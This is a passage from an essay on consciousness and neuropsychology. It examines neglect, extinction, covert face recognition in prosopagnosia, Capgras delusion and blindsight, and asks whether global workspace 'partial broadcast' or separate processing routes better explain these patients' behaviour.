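Competition also decreases when the two sides form one object. Patients can report shapes on both sides if the shapes together create the illusory outline of a single figure. Two shapes that look like the eyes of a face are also harder to extinguish. The meaning of the left stimulus can also reduce extinction, which is less common when that stimulus is a spider. *Implicit Selective Attention*, a 2023 review, reports that stimuli previously associated with fear or reward can overcome neglect. To have this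 effect, a stimulus must be processed to some extent before the patient is aware of it, although a few simple features may be enough to trigger the response to a spider.

Bisiach and Luzzatti showed in 1978 that a similar recovery can happen in memory. They asked two patients from Milan to imagine standing on one side of the cathedral square and describe it. The patients left out buildings on their left. When they imagined standing on the opposite side, they described those buildings and left out the ones they had just named. So they remembered the whole square, but could report only the part on the right of the imagined view.

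These recoveries make a complete and permanent disconnection unlikely, because naming a letter or erasing a few lines could not restore report of the left side if the injury had cut it off. Damage to the connecting fibres could still put stimuli on the left at a competitive disadvantage, which extra attention or less competition can offset. Neglect therefore fits the preconscious category of Dehaene and colleagues better than GY's blindsight does. It is also a weak case of partial broadcast, because a stimulus that wins the competition seems to become available for naming, remembering and reasoning together.

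Two findings fit this picture less easily. Smania and colleagues (1996) described a single patient who missed fewer stimuli when he signalled his answer with his eyes than when he spoke. Vuilleumier and Rafal (1999) gave patients the same displays with two different questions. The patients missed shapes on the left when they had to say whether shapes had appeared on the left, the right or both sides, but they could count the shapes when asked how many there were.

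The counting result may be a case of partial broadcast, in which the left shape reaches the process that counts but not the one that reports locations. But the patients knew which question to expect, and someone who plans to count may treat the shapes as a group, which reduces the competition between them. The left shape would then enter the workspace only on counting trials. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by waiting until the shapes had disappeared to ask the question. If patients could still count shapes that they could not locate, a difference in attention would no longer explain the result.

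## Covert face recognition in prosopagnosia

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar people by their faces. Unlike people with neglect, who might not notice a face, they have no trouble noticing one, but even a close relative can look like a stranger. Some people have the condition all their lives, and others acquire it through a brain injury. Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024) note in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* that patients still recognise people by voice or name, and often learn to use clues such as clothing.

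In the 1980s, several researchers found that some patients with prosopagnosia responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces on indirect tests, even though they could not name the familiar ones. The researchers called this covert recognition, and it suggested that the patients' brains recognised faces normally but the result never reached consciousness. Alternatively, these patients may recognise faces only weakly, and the indirect tests can detect a signal too weak for them to name anyone.

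### Perceiving a face and knowing whose it is

A person might fail to recognise a face because they perceive its shape poorly (the apperceptive variant), have lost the memory of it (amnestic) or cannot connect the two (associative). Barton, Duchaine and Albonico (2024), in *Imagery and perception in acquired prosopagnosia*, compared these variants in 23 patients tested over more than two decades. To test perception, they showed three faces and asked which one differed slightly, for instance in the distance between the eyes. To test memory without showing a face, they asked patients to imagine two celebrities and compare their features.

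One man with damage to the occipital and temporal lobes on both sides took an average of 15 seconds per correct answer on the perception test, compared with 4 seconds for healthy people. But he answered 86 per cent of the imagery questions correctly, which is within the normal range. A woman with damage further forward in both temporal lobes performed almost normally on an earlier version of the perception test but scored 50 per cent on imagery, no better than guessing.

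The associative variant would fit the idea of a working recognition system cut off from consciousness, because both perception and memory should be intact. It is also the hardest variant to establish. Four patients with damage to the front of the right temporal lobe came close to being clear cases, but Barton and colleagues could diagnose them only by ruling out the other variants.

### Skin responses to the right name

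When something arouses people, they sweat slightly, and their skin conducts electricity better. Bauer (1984), in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, used this effect to adapt the guilty knowledge test, in which an examiner looks for a stronger bodily response to a detail that only the culprit would know. He showed a patient photographs of celebrities and the patient's family, and gave him five names for each face, one of them correct.

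The patient could not identify any of the faces. When he had to choose one of the five names, he did no better than chance (20 per cent), so reluctance to answer when unsure can't explain his failure. Yet his skin responses distinguished the correct name from the wrong ones far more accurately than his choices did.

A feeling that the face was familiar can't explain this response, because he had looked at the same face before hearing all five names. The correct name can't just have been more familiar than the others either, or he would probably have chosen it more often. His brain must have connected that face with that name. In 1985, Tranel and Damasio found that two patients had larger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Their test did not involve matching names to faces, so a general sense of familiarity could have produced the result.

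### How faces affected PH's responses to names

The best-known behavioural studies are of PH, a man who could not recognise any faces after a head injury but still knew people by their names. In 1987, De Haan, Young and Newcombe tested him with tasks that did not require him to identify the faces. He was faster at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person when the faces were familiar. This advantage appeared only when he matched faces by their internal features, such as the eyes and mouth, so he was not just relying on familiar hairstyles.

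In another task, PH sorted printed names by occupation while a distracting face appeared. He was slower when the face belonged to someone from the other category, such as a politician's face with a pop star's name. The experimenters matched the two groups of faces for appearance, so politicians' suits or haircuts can't explain the interference. Information about who the person was, or at least their occupation, had affected PH's response to the name, as unseen pictures affect responses to other stimuli in neglect.

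PH also learned to pair a face with a name or occupation more easily when the pairing was true. He covertly recognised even people he had first met after his injury, so his brain had stored new faces that he had never consciously recognised.

Later tests of PH make it harder to accept De Haan and colleagues' conclusion that much of his face processing was intact. Barton and colleagues report that he scored below normal on a standard test of matching unfamiliar faces (37 out of 54) and was also poor at imagining faces. PH therefore had trouble with perception and memory as well as with conscious recognition.

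Covert recognition is also far from universal. The patient LH did not show it after an injury to the occipital and temporal lobes on both sides and the front of the right temporal lobe. Researchers took its absence as a sign that he had lost his memories of faces. Barton and colleagues found independent evidence of that loss, since he answered only 64 per cent of the imagery questions correctly. But PH, who also had poor imagery, did show covert recognition, so the imagery test can't reliably predict who will have it.

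### Brain responses in developmental prosopagnosia

Electrical recordings can show roughly how far the brain processes a face. Researchers usually take the N250, a wave over the back of the head about a quarter of a second after a face appears, as a sign that the face has matched a stored visual memory. A later wave, the P600f, is linked to recalling who the person is.

Eimer and colleagues (2012) looked for the N250 and P600f waves in 12 people with developmental prosopagnosia. According to *The Neural Correlates of Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a 2023 review, six of them showed an N250, but in 11 of the 12, the famous faces they failed to recognise produced no P600f. In half the group, then, the brain seems to have matched a face with a memory without retrieving much about the person.

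The same review describes an experiment by Parketny and colleagues (2015), in which ten people with developmental prosopagnosia had to identify a target face. Both waves appeared, but later than in healthy people. This result suggests that their recognition is slow or weak, at least for faces they are looking out for. It is harder to explain if the connection is completely missing.

MCG, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, showed a different pattern. *Face Recognition Deficits in a Patient With Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) reports that a face's identity did not affect her N250 but did affect her N400, a wave associated with linking a face to knowledge about the person. This is odd if a face must match a visual memory before it can evoke that knowledge. The match may have happened at a more abstract level, as the study proposes, or the N250 effect may have been too small to detect in one patient.

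Behavioural evidence from people who have always had prosopagnosia is less clear. *Face Perception and Test Reliabilities in Congenital Prosopagnosia in Seven Tests* (2016) found that they extracted some information about identity automatically, because they could use it in a recognition test they had not expected. But they still had to answer deliberately, so the result shows that they learned faces without trying to, which is different from recognising them without knowing it.

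### Separate routes and the Capgras delusion

Bauer explained his patient's skin responses by proposing two routes from vision to the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion and memory. On this account, the lower (ventral) route identifies the person and the upper (dorsal) route produces an emotional response. A patient with damage to the ventral route would respond emotionally to a face without knowing whose it is.

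If the routes are separate, some people should have the reverse problem. Ellis and Young suggested that this happens in the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close to the patient. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* calls their proposal "inverse prosopagnosia". The patient sees that a woman looks exactly like his wife, but her face does not produce the usual emotional response, so she feels like a stranger. Ellis and Young predicted that people with the delusion would lack the normal skin response to familiar faces. Ellis and colleagues later confirmed this, as *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (2019) recounts.

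This is impressive support, because the prediction came before the data. *Unconscious knowledge* also cites people with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes, who likewise recognise faces but lack the skin response. But they do not typically think their relatives are impostors, so a missing emotional response can't be enough to cause the delusion.

It's also uncertain whether people with the Capgras delusion recognise others normally. Fiacconi, Barkley and colleagues (2014), in *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*, tested a man who had developed the delusion with Lewy body dementia. He was poor at recognising famous people from their faces and voices, but not from their names. A patient with the same dementia but no delusion did not have this problem. One case can't overturn the theory, but it makes Capgras a less exact opposite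 of prosopagnosia.

Even if Capgras were the exact opposite of prosopagnosia, that would not prove that there are two routes from the eye, because a double dissociation does not show where two processes separate. A single recognition system could lose only its connection to arousal in Capgras, while in prosopagnosia its output could be too weak for the patient to name the face but strong enough to produce a skin response.

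PH's results are a more serious problem for an emotional route. A route that registered only whether a face was emotionally significant would not slow his sorting of a pop star's name or help him learn the true occupation of a person whose face he did not recognize. To produce these effects, the route would have to carry specific facts about people, which would give it much of the function assigned to the other route.

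### A weak link between face and person

In 1991, Burton and colleagues proposed an explanation that needs only one route. In their interactive activation model, each familiar face has a face recognition unit, which responds to any recognisable photograph of that person. This unit passes activation to a person identity node, which the person's name can also activate. The node connects to units for facts about the person, such as an occupation, and these units connect to the identity nodes of other people with the same occupation. A viewer recognises someone when the person identity node reaches a threshold.

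DeGutis, Chiu and colleagues (2014) explain in *Face processing improvements in prosopagnosia* that, on this model, covert recognition comes from weak links between the face recognition units and the person identity nodes. A face still activates the right node, but not enough for the patient to recognise the person.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.6 and a politician's face raises the activation of its recognition unit to the maximum of 1. A healthy link to the person node passes on 0.8 of this activation, and a weakened link passes on 0.4. The person node passes half its activation to a "politician" unit, which passes half of its own activation to the nodes of other politicians. The viewer then reads another politician's name, which adds 0.1 to that person's node every 50 milliseconds. For simplicity, the table leaves out feedback and competition between units.

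| Illustrative value | No face shown | Weakened link | Healthy link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node of the person shown | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Viewer recognises the face | – | No | Yes |
| "Politician" unit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Other politician's node before the name appears | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Time to recognise the other politician's name | 300 ms | 250 ms | 200 ms |

With the weakened link, the viewer can't recognise the face but still recognises the related name 50 milliseconds sooner. A politician's face interferes in a similar way, by partly activating "politician" when the correct answer is "pop star". True names are easier to learn because the face and the name already activate the same node.

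If covert recognition depends on a weak signal, its effects should usually be smaller than normal, whereas an intact but disconnected system should produce effects of normal size. De Haan and colleagues thought that PH's performance was comparable to normal, which favours the intact system. But patients with brain damage often respond slowly, which can make a difference in reaction time look larger than it would in healthy people. A fair comparison would have to allow for this.

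Bauer's patient is harder to explain. If a face partly activates the right person node, the correct name should activate it further than a wrong name would activate any other node. The patient could then have chosen the name that produced the most activation. The weak link alone therefore doesn't explain why he chose at chance while his skin responses were accurate. The model also needs the reasonable assumption that activation below the threshold can affect arousal but not deliberate choices.

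### Partial knowledge in a damaged network

In *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) placed the damage in the visual system itself. Their artificial neural network represented each person as a pattern of activity across many units, rather than with a separate unit for each person. The strengths of the connections between units stored which face went with which name. They trained the network and then damaged the parts that corresponded to vision.

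The damaged network often failed to name a face correctly, but it showed covert recognition in three kinds of task because its remaining connections still stored part of what it had learned. A face moved the network's activity towards the correct pattern, but not all the way. Relearning a face's true name needed only small changes to these connections, whereas learning a false name required counteracting what they stored.

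Similarly, healthy people relearning a language they have mostly forgotten may fail to recall a word and still relearn it faster than they would learn a new one. This doesn't show that they had known the word perfectly all along without being aware of it. *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia* (1992) argues that patients' faster learning of true names likewise fits either normal recognition without awareness or poor recognition.

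One weakened system can look like two separate systems, only one of which has failed, as with the patients who compared pictures better than they named them. *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (Farah, 1994) criticises the related assumption that undamaged parts of the brain still work as they did before an injury. In a network whose parts constantly influence one another, damage to vision also affects memory and naming, so a patient's failure at naming does not show where the damage is.

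The network shows that one damaged system could produce the patients' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that this happens in their brains. Young and Burton (1999), in *Simulating face recognition*, objected that the network simulated only the results it had been built to simulate. They preferred the interactive activation model, which its developers had extended step by step to explain many findings about normal face recognition.

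Both models treat covert recognition as the product of a weakened process and differ mainly over where the weakness lies. PH's poor face matching fits damage to perception better than damage confined to the link between a perceived face and a person, although he could have had both.

### Recognition after a prompt

In 1990, Sergent and Poncet found that PV, a patient with severe prosopagnosia, could sometimes recognise faces consciously if she had the right prompt. They showed her eight faces at once, and she could not name any. They then told her that all eight people had the same profession. According to Pitcher and colleagues, PV said they were politicians, named seven and gave specific biographical details about the eighth. She said these were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years.

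She then named all eight of a group of actors, but none of a group of singers or a group of television personalities. When she saw the faces one at a time afterwards, she recognised none of them, including the 15 she had just named. PH improved in only one of six categories, even though the experimenters told him which profession each group shared. He could still name those faces individually soon afterwards, but not two months later.

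PV might have thought of famous politicians and matched them to crude clues, such as baldness or a large nose. A short list of candidates makes even poor visual information much more useful. But guessing from a list is unlikely to be the whole explanation. PV had just named 15 of the faces before she saw them individually, so she would have had a short list then too, and she still recognised none.

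These results are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the recognition system is intact but has lost all contact with awareness, since telling someone about a profession can't repair a severed connection. Separate routes for emotion and identity don't explain the recovery either. PV regained names and biographies, so her route for identity must still have been partly working. An emotional route might still exist, but her case gives no particular reason to assume one.

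The interactive activation model accounts for the recovery more easily. In the example above, suppose that knowing the profession fully activates the "politician" unit, and that this unit sends half its activation back to every politician's node. A politician whose face is shown then reaches 0.9, which is enough for recognition, while one whose face isn't shown reaches only 0.5. Neither the face nor the profession alone is enough. Without the prompt, the node falls back to 0.4, which explains why the benefit disappears.

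This explanation is incomplete. PV had been looking at the same eight faces before the prompt, so all of them should already have been sending some activation to "politician", yet she recognised none. The experimenters had told her only that the people shared a profession, so she may have had to search for it deliberately. The model also doesn't explain why the prompt failed with singers. The damaged network could use the profession in a similar way, as extra information that helps it settle on the right pattern, but in 1999 Burton and Young, in *Simulation and explanation*, still disagreed with O'Reilly and Farah about how to explain provoked recognition.

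When the prompt worked, PV could name people, recall facts about them and say that she had recognised them. These abilities returned together, as we would expect if a signal had become strong enough for general use. If the prompt had repaired the connection to just one consumer, she might, for instance, have named people without any sense of recognising their faces.

Pitcher and colleagues tried a different prompt, showing several photographs of the same person together, with Herschel, a 66-year-old man who developed prosopagnosia after two strokes. They first showed him photographs one at a time, for three seconds each. These included six photographs of each of ten celebrities, mixed with photographs of people he did not know. He failed to recognise six of the celebrities from any single photograph. When he then saw all six photographs of each person together, he recognised three of those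 six people, including King Charles and Paul McCartney. Five weeks later, he again recognised McCartney only from the group of photographs. He never claimed to recognise any of the unfamiliar people.

Pitcher and colleagues suggest that each photograph activates the same face recognition unit in a slightly different way, so several photographs together activate it more strongly than any one could. This fits brain scans in which Herschel's face-sensitive areas still responded, but more weakly than normal.

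His recognition was unstable, however. He recognised five of six photographs of Margaret Thatcher in the first session and only one of the same six in the second. Some of his successes with the groups may therefore have come from having a second try. If seeing the photographs together gave no advantage, he should sometimes have recognised a person from a single photograph and then failed with the group. This never happened, while the opposite happened four times. If both outcomes were equally likely, all four cases would go this way about one time in sixteen.

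Herschel also had unlimited time with the groups, and the experimenters told him that all six photographs showed the same person. Pitcher and colleagues doubt that timing mattered, because in the first session he began to answer about six seconds after a group he recognised appeared. But they did not test whether he would have done as well with one photograph if he had been given the same amount of time and asked again to identify the person.

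## Partial broadcast or processing outside the workspace

When PV learned that the people in eight photographs shared a profession, she simultaneously regained their names, facts about their lives and the sense of recognising them. If partial broadcast occurs, patients should sometimes keep some abilities like these and lose others. We should expect the same if a dedicated route outside the workspace supplies only the abilities that survive. So we can't distinguish the two hypotheses from a list of what patients can and can't do without also examining what each assumes.

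### The two arguments

The case for partial broadcast has four premises:

1. A patient can use a piece of information in a deliberate act, such as saying which way a line runs.
2. Deliberate acts can use only information that the workspace has distributed.
3. The patient cannot report the information, even in a fair test.
4. The processes that produce reports still work for other information.

It follows that the workspace has distributed the information without its reaching whatever judges that there is something to report.

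Guesses in blindsight are deliberate acts. DF's grasp is a less clear example, because she decides to pick up the block but its width affects only how she does it. The argument's weakest premise is that deliberate acts can use only information from the workspace, since healthy people can apply a rule they adopted beforehand to numbers shown too briefly to see. Workspace theorists therefore need a narrower claim, which *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* attributes to them: a stimulus has to enter the workspace before a person can respond to it in a flexible, non-routine way. Choosing between two words that the experimenter supplied in advance may not be flexible enough to require the workspace. Phillips would also reject the premise about report, since he thinks that blindsight patients see faintly and are reluctant to say so.

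The case for processing outside the workspace has three premises:

1. Any consumer still connected to the workspace can put its contents to new uses.
2. The patient cannot put the information to certain new uses, although the consumers those uses require work normally with other information.
3. Some other route could carry the information to the responses that survive.

If all three are true, the information probably travels by that route and never enters the workspace.

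The premise about new uses comes from the theory. According to *Theories of Consciousness*, broadcast information is available to every cognitive mechanism "without further processing". A defender of partial broadcast has to weaken "every" but can keep the rest of this claim.

GY's failure on the exclusion task is the clearest example of failing to put information to a new use, because he could name the opposite location in his sighted field. However, *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task* (Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues, 2014) points out that people can also fail this kind of task because they have a weak experience and either don't realise it is affecting their answer or can't resist it.

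There is good evidence that another route guides DF's grip and the eye movements of blindsight patients, but the evidence that one produces spoken guesses is poor. Covert face recognition may not need a second route, since a weakened link in the ordinary one explains most of the results.

A defender of partial broadcast can explain any new failure by assuming that one more connection is missing. To explain GY's errors this way, they would have to assume that information about the pattern's location reaches neither the process that judges whether something appeared nor the one that works out the opposite location. Each such assumption removes a prediction that would have distinguished partial broadcast from a dedicated route. If the content reaches no process that can use it flexibly, there is little reason to say that it is in the workspace.

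### Why the number of consumers does not decide

In blindsight, visual information can affect eye movements, pointing, spatial attention, skin conductance and guesses, while DF's information about width seems to affect little besides her grip. How close either case is to broadcast depends on whether the systems that use the information receive it through a shared channel that can also serve new purposes, not on how many systems use it. A smoke detector wired to a bell, a lamp and a door lock controls three devices without such a channel, while a telephone switchboard provides one even when it connects a call to only one telephone.

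One way to look for a channel shared by two responses is to compare their errors. Suppose a patient points to a light in his blind field and also guesses whether it was in the upper or lower half, and each response puts the light in the correct half on 80 per cent of trials. If the errors are independent, both responses will be wrong on 4 per cent of trials. If both depend on the same content, they could be wrong together on as many as 20 per cent. DB pointed to targets much more accurately than he moved his eyes to them, so at least some of the error in his pointing and eye movements must have arisen separately.

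Shared errors wouldn't be enough to show that both responses draw on the workspace, because both could depend on the same noisy signal in the thalamus or in the motion area MT. An experimenter would also have to show that the patient could use the information for a task he had not prepared for.

### Five tests applied to the patients

A new task is a fair test of broadcast only if the experimenter sets it after the stimulus has gone, because otherwise the patient can prepare a rule in advance that the stimulus then triggers. It is harder to prepare to oppose a habitual response, though a patient can still fail to do so because their experience of the stimulus is weak. Retaining information over a delay is weaker evidence of broadcast, since the brain may store information passively outside the workspace.

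If a patient can report a stimulus as soon as he attends to it, the information was probably available to the workspace but had not yet entered it. *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness* describes this condition, which Block calls "broad cognitive accessibility", as an intermediate level between unconscious information and information in the workspace. Partial broadcast is also intermediate, but this condition differs from it because the workspace has not yet distributed the content to anything.

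Activity in the frontal lobe is not enough to show ignition. Kozuch says in *A new low* that the first forward wave takes about 150 milliseconds to reach prefrontal cortex. A brief early response could therefore occur there even if the activity did not go on to sustain itself.

In the table, a dash means that the evidence considered so far gives no clear result.

| Case | New task | Opposing a habit | Delay | Attention restores report | Ignition |
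|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Unseen cues direct GY's attention, but he knew the rule beforehand | GY names the location he should avoid | – | Attention improves GY's responses while he still reports nothing | Frontal activity in type 2 only |
| DF and the width of a block | She cannot compare widths or show them with her fingers | – | Her grip stops following width by two seconds | Looking longer does not help | – |
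| Neglect | Patients choose at chance between pictures that produce priming | Patients cannot deliberately avoid the names of unseen pictures | – | Often, once someone directs attention to the left | – |
| Extinction | EM can match objects she cannot name | – | – | Usually, once nothing competes on the right | More long-distance communication when a patient reports a face |
| Covert face recognition | Bauer's patient picks names at chance | – | PH learns faces he never consciously recognises | Attention is not enough, but a shared profession sometimes helps | A late wave linked to identity is missing in 11 of 12 people with the developmental form |

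Derrien and colleagues cite a brain-imaging result that showed activity in the upper outer part of the frontal lobe in type 2 blindsight, where patients feel that something happened, but not in type 1. The workspace theory predicts this difference, although the activity may reflect the decision to say "yes".

Simple experiments could fill several of the gaps. An experimenter could ask DF to pick up the narrower of two blocks, or show GY a pattern in his blind field and wait five seconds before telling him what to do with its location.

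The evidence supports different explanations for different patients. DF quickly loses information about width and can't use it to make a judgement, which fits a dedicated route. In neglect and extinction, directing attention to a stimulus or removing its competitor can make it reportable, so competition seems to have kept it out of the workspace. Covert recognition looks more like the result of a signal too weak for general use. EM's matching looks most like partial broadcast, but if she knew only that the left-hand object was some sort of animal, that knowledge might have been available to every consumer.

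There is no reason to expect one explanation to fit all these patients. They have damage in different places, and they are all called "unaware" only because they all fail to report something. Even a single patient may need two explanations. For example, GY's sense of fast movement could be in his workspace while the colour of a patch is not.

### Workspace accounts of the syndromes

Naccache, who developed the theory with Dehaene, argues in his review *Visual consciousness explained by its impairments* that a global workspace can account for blindsight, visual form agnosia, optic ataxia and neglect. In this model, the fault can differ between disorders, since information can stay out of the workspace because it is weak, lacks the necessary connections or is not attended to.

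Optic ataxia is a useful comparison because patients can describe an object's position but miss it when they reach for it. The position is evidently in the workspace, but it doesn't guide immediate reaching. The more likely explanation is that immediate reaching normally depends on the dorsal stream, and damage there removed its usual source of information. Partial broadcast to every consumer except the hand is less likely, because the patient IG used a remembered percept to set her grip after a delay, so information in her workspace could reach her hand.

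A theory that offers three reasons for failure can fit many patterns of results, so its success with these syndromes is weak evidence for it. Derrien and colleagues show this for blindsight by fitting the workspace theory both to the view that blindsight is unconscious and to the view that it is degraded conscious vision. In either version, damage leaves too little long-range activity for ignition. The theory becomes easier to test if researchers first identify which fault a patient has, for example by tracing the surviving fibres, and then predict which treatment or cue will restore report.

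The local recurrency theory, which Kozuch defends, explains blindsight without the workspace. On this theory, visual consciousness requires feedback loops within visual cortex. Losing V1 breaks the loops, but areas such as MT still receive signals through the thalamus and can support guesses. Kozuch's main evidence is a 2001 experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh. A magnetic pulse to MT usually makes people see a moving flash, but participants saw none if a second pulse disrupted V1 about 25 milliseconds later.

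If this theory is right, we cannot tell from a patient's lack of visual experience whether broadcast has occurred, because the workspace might distribute information from MT that the patient never experiences as visual. Derrien and colleagues object that the theory does not easily explain why patients without V1 sometimes feel that something is there.

Brogaard and colleagues argue more directly against the workspace theory, citing two patients with frontal lobe damage who seem to be conscious of information that they cannot combine in a task. Their argument from neglect concerns only integrated information theory.

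One of them, RJ, struggled with a 12-piece jigsaw. Baddeley and Wilson (1988) saw him pick up pieces that the picture showed could not fit and keep turning them in the hope that they would. He seemed unable to consider a piece's shape and its pattern together. Brogaard and colleagues infer that he saw both properties but that his workspace did not hold them together. Defenders of the workspace theory can answer that both were available and that his planning was at fault, since frontal damage often impairs planning. Damage to a system that uses broadcast information is not a failure of the broadcast itself.

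The other patient, IS, is harder to explain this way. When Konow and Pribram (1970) asked her to draw a square, she kept drawing circles, and on another occasion she drew something like a letter A in response to almost every instruction. She recognised her mistakes immediately and noticed when someone else made the same kind of mistake. She could also copy a shape that was in front of her, so she had not lost the ability to draw.

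Brogaard and colleagues conclude that IS was conscious of an instruction that had not been broadcast. But the instruction reached the processes that let her recognise and discuss her errors, and failed only to control her drawing. If broadcast has to reach every process that could use the information, IS is a counterexample to the claim that consciousness requires broadcast. If it has to reach only many of them, she may be a better case of partial broadcast than any of the patients with visual disorders, although her problem is the reverse of theirs, since she can report the information but can't act on it.

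She may instead have been unable to stop repeating a movement she had just made, as often happens after frontal damage. The instruction could have reached the drawing process but been too weak to override the old movement, while a shape in plain view was strong enough to do so. Asking her to draw the requested shape after a long break, before she had drawn anything else, would help separate these explanations.

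### What a prompted guess puts into the workspace

A report is a statement of what someone perceives. When a blindsight patient says "vertical", he is talking about the line, but only because the experimenter told him to choose. He doesn't claim to have perceived anything, and he would often deny that he had.

GY's behaviour suggests that he uses different standards for reports and guesses. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* reports that he was biased towards "no" when asked whether a stimulus was there, but lost this bias when told to guess if he wasn't sure, even though the question was still whether a stimulus was there. This supports Phillips's claim that much of GY's caution concerns how he answers, and it also means that his guesses are not simply reports with a different label.

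According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, success at telling stimuli apart, even by guessing, can be good evidence of access consciousness if the task is new or requires a strategy. Few blindsight experiments meet that condition, since patients usually choose between the same two answers for hundreds of trials.

Brogaard argues that a patient's guess does involve the workspace, because information about the stimulus is broadcast to working memory, where the patient can use and report it. The patient then has a conscious thought, such as "something is there", but no visual experience, because information about how the colour or shape looks never reaches working memory. Brogaard therefore calls the visual process unconscious but accepts that the patient is conscious of something.

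Her account combines two contents that should be separated: visual information, such as the position and tilt of a line, and a hunch based on it, such as the thought that "vertical" is the better answer. Once the patient has guessed, the hunch is in his workspace, since he can remember it, repeat it or bet on it. But this doesn't show that the visual information was ever in the workspace.

The distinction suggests how a guess could arise outside the workspace. The experimenter's question makes the patient think of both "vertical" and "horizontal". A visual area needs only to make one of these words slightly more likely to be chosen, and doesn't have to send a description of the line to the speech system. This would explain the step that Block described only as "somehow", and it also fits GY's mistakes in the exclusion task. But nobody has traced such an influence in the brain.

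Derrien and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain blindsense, the disputed condition in which patients feel a stimulus but guess at chance. They suggest that the attention system detects something and activates the workspace, which then receives only the information that something is there. In blindsight, on their account, the visual information has no connection to the workspace.

An experiment could test how much reaches the workspace beyond the hunch. Suppose a light appears at one of eight positions, four in the upper half of the blind field and four in the lower, and the patient guesses the half correctly 80 per cent of the time, wherever the light is. Several seconds later, the experimenter unexpectedly asks him to choose among all eight positions. If he has kept only his guess, he can do no better than pick one of the four positions in that half, and he will be right on

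$$0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 20\ \text{per cent}$$

of trials, compared with 12.5 per cent for someone who knows nothing. A reliably higher score would mean that more than the hunch had survived. It would not prove broadcast, since a passive store could hold the position, but a score of 20 per cent would be good evidence that only the hunch was available.

The same caution applies to asking GY to guess a pattern's location and then name the opposite one. If he says "upper" aloud and then "lower", he may be reversing his own word. Success would show that he could use his guess flexibly, but only failure would tell us much about the visual information behind it.

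Vuilleumier and Landis (1998) showed patients with neglect four notched black discs arranged so that healthy people see a white rectangle in front of them. Brogaard and colleagues report that the patients marked the middle of the whole rectangle while denying that they saw the discs on the left. Information from those discs shaped a conscious percept, but the patients could not report it. The workspace could have received the completed rectangle without the left discs, so this result too does not establish partial broadcast.

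### Superblindsight

In Block's superblindsight thought experiment, someone with ordinary blindsight learns to prompt himself to guess, and to judge when a guess is worth making. Eventually he simply knows that there is an X in his blind field, and can say so and act on it, but he has no visual experience of it.

Block rejects a common argument about the purpose of consciousness, which holds that visual experience is what lets people use information to act. The argument draws on the psychologist Anthony Marcel's observation that a thirsty person with blindsight would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Block replies that such a patient lacks both experience and access, so the example doesn't show which of the two he would need in order to reach. Block also notes that patients probably can't see shapes in the blind field well enough to pick out a glass, so the man may stay thirsty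 because he has too little information.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his reply on that possibility. As Brogaard summarises it, he thinks two kinds of consciousness are unnecessary, because contents differ in richness and influence. A blindsight patient's information is too sparse to make him act without a prompt. If it became rich enough for superblindsight, Dennett would see no remaining difference that requires a second kind of consciousness.

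An example shows how much a prompt contributes. Suppose a patient detects 80 per cent of the objects in his blind field and wrongly guesses "yes" 20 per cent of the time when there is no object. In an experiment where an object appears half the time, his "yes" is right 80 per cent of the time. If he prompts himself all day and an object is there on only one occasion in a hundred, his "yes" is right about 4 per cent of the time. He could demand more evidence before saying "yes" and so cut his false alarms to one in a thousand, but he would then miss 92 per cent of the objects, and his "yes" would still be wrong more often than right. So he can't acquire superblindsight just by learning to prompt himself.

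HU's case makes Dennett's reply less convincing. He guessed correctly on 99 per cent of trials whether a light had appeared. Even if lights were rare, he could have set a criterion strict enough to be right almost every time he said "yes" and still have caught more than four in five of them. Yet he maintained that he never saw them. DB's case also counts against the idea that blindsight is always poorer than sight. Trevethan and colleagues (2007), whose experiment Brogaard describes, found that he detected faint striped patches on 87 per cent of trials in his blind field but performed at chance in his sighted field.

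Dennett could answer that knowing a light is there, however reliably, is still sparse content because it doesn't include the light's shape, colour or distance. That is fair, but richness then depends on how many things a person knows about an object, which is different from signal strength.

Brogaard objects that a superblindsight patient would have some experience, because a thought that comes to mind has a character of its own even when it involves no image. He would be conscious of the X in the way that someone is conscious of an abstract thought. *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) also denies that Block has found access without experience. It proposes excluding "weak dispositional states" from access consciousness, so that merely being able to produce an answer when prompted would not qualify. By contrast, David Chalmers counted information as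 access-conscious if it is directly available to guide behaviour, even if it isn't yet in working memory.

Whether a patient has to prompt himself or simply knows what the object is matters for the question of broadcast. A patient who regularly asks himself "X or O?" may still have only hunches in his workspace. If he finds himself thinking about an X without having considered the alternatives, his workspace contains the object's identity, whatever the experience is like, but it could still lack the object's exact size or tilt.

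No one has reported such a patient. Sahraie and colleagues (2006) came closest when they trained people with blindsight for three months. The patients' correct responses increased by 25 per cent, according to Brogaard, but they also reported being more aware of the right answer. Training may therefore produce both access and some kind of experience, although better guessing could also have made the patients more confident.

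### A real intermediate state or a vague boundary

A broadcast could be partial in strength, reach or content. The theory leaves little room for a broadcast at half strength. Dehaene (2026) presents ignition as one of the theory's key predictions in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*. In the opening lecture of the same course, *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, he describes a gradual build-up of activity followed by all-or-none ignition.

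Even if ignition is all-or-none, the workspace could ignite fully while damaged fibres keep the content from reaching one consumer. This kind of partial broadcast is a definite state with a recognisable pattern. The same consumer would fail however strong the stimulus was, while the others could use the content for new tasks and hold it in working memory. If consumers instead dropped out one after another as the stimulus weakened, they would probably just need different amounts of evidence. We could then draw the line between broadcast and no broadcast in several places without getting any fact about the brain wrong.

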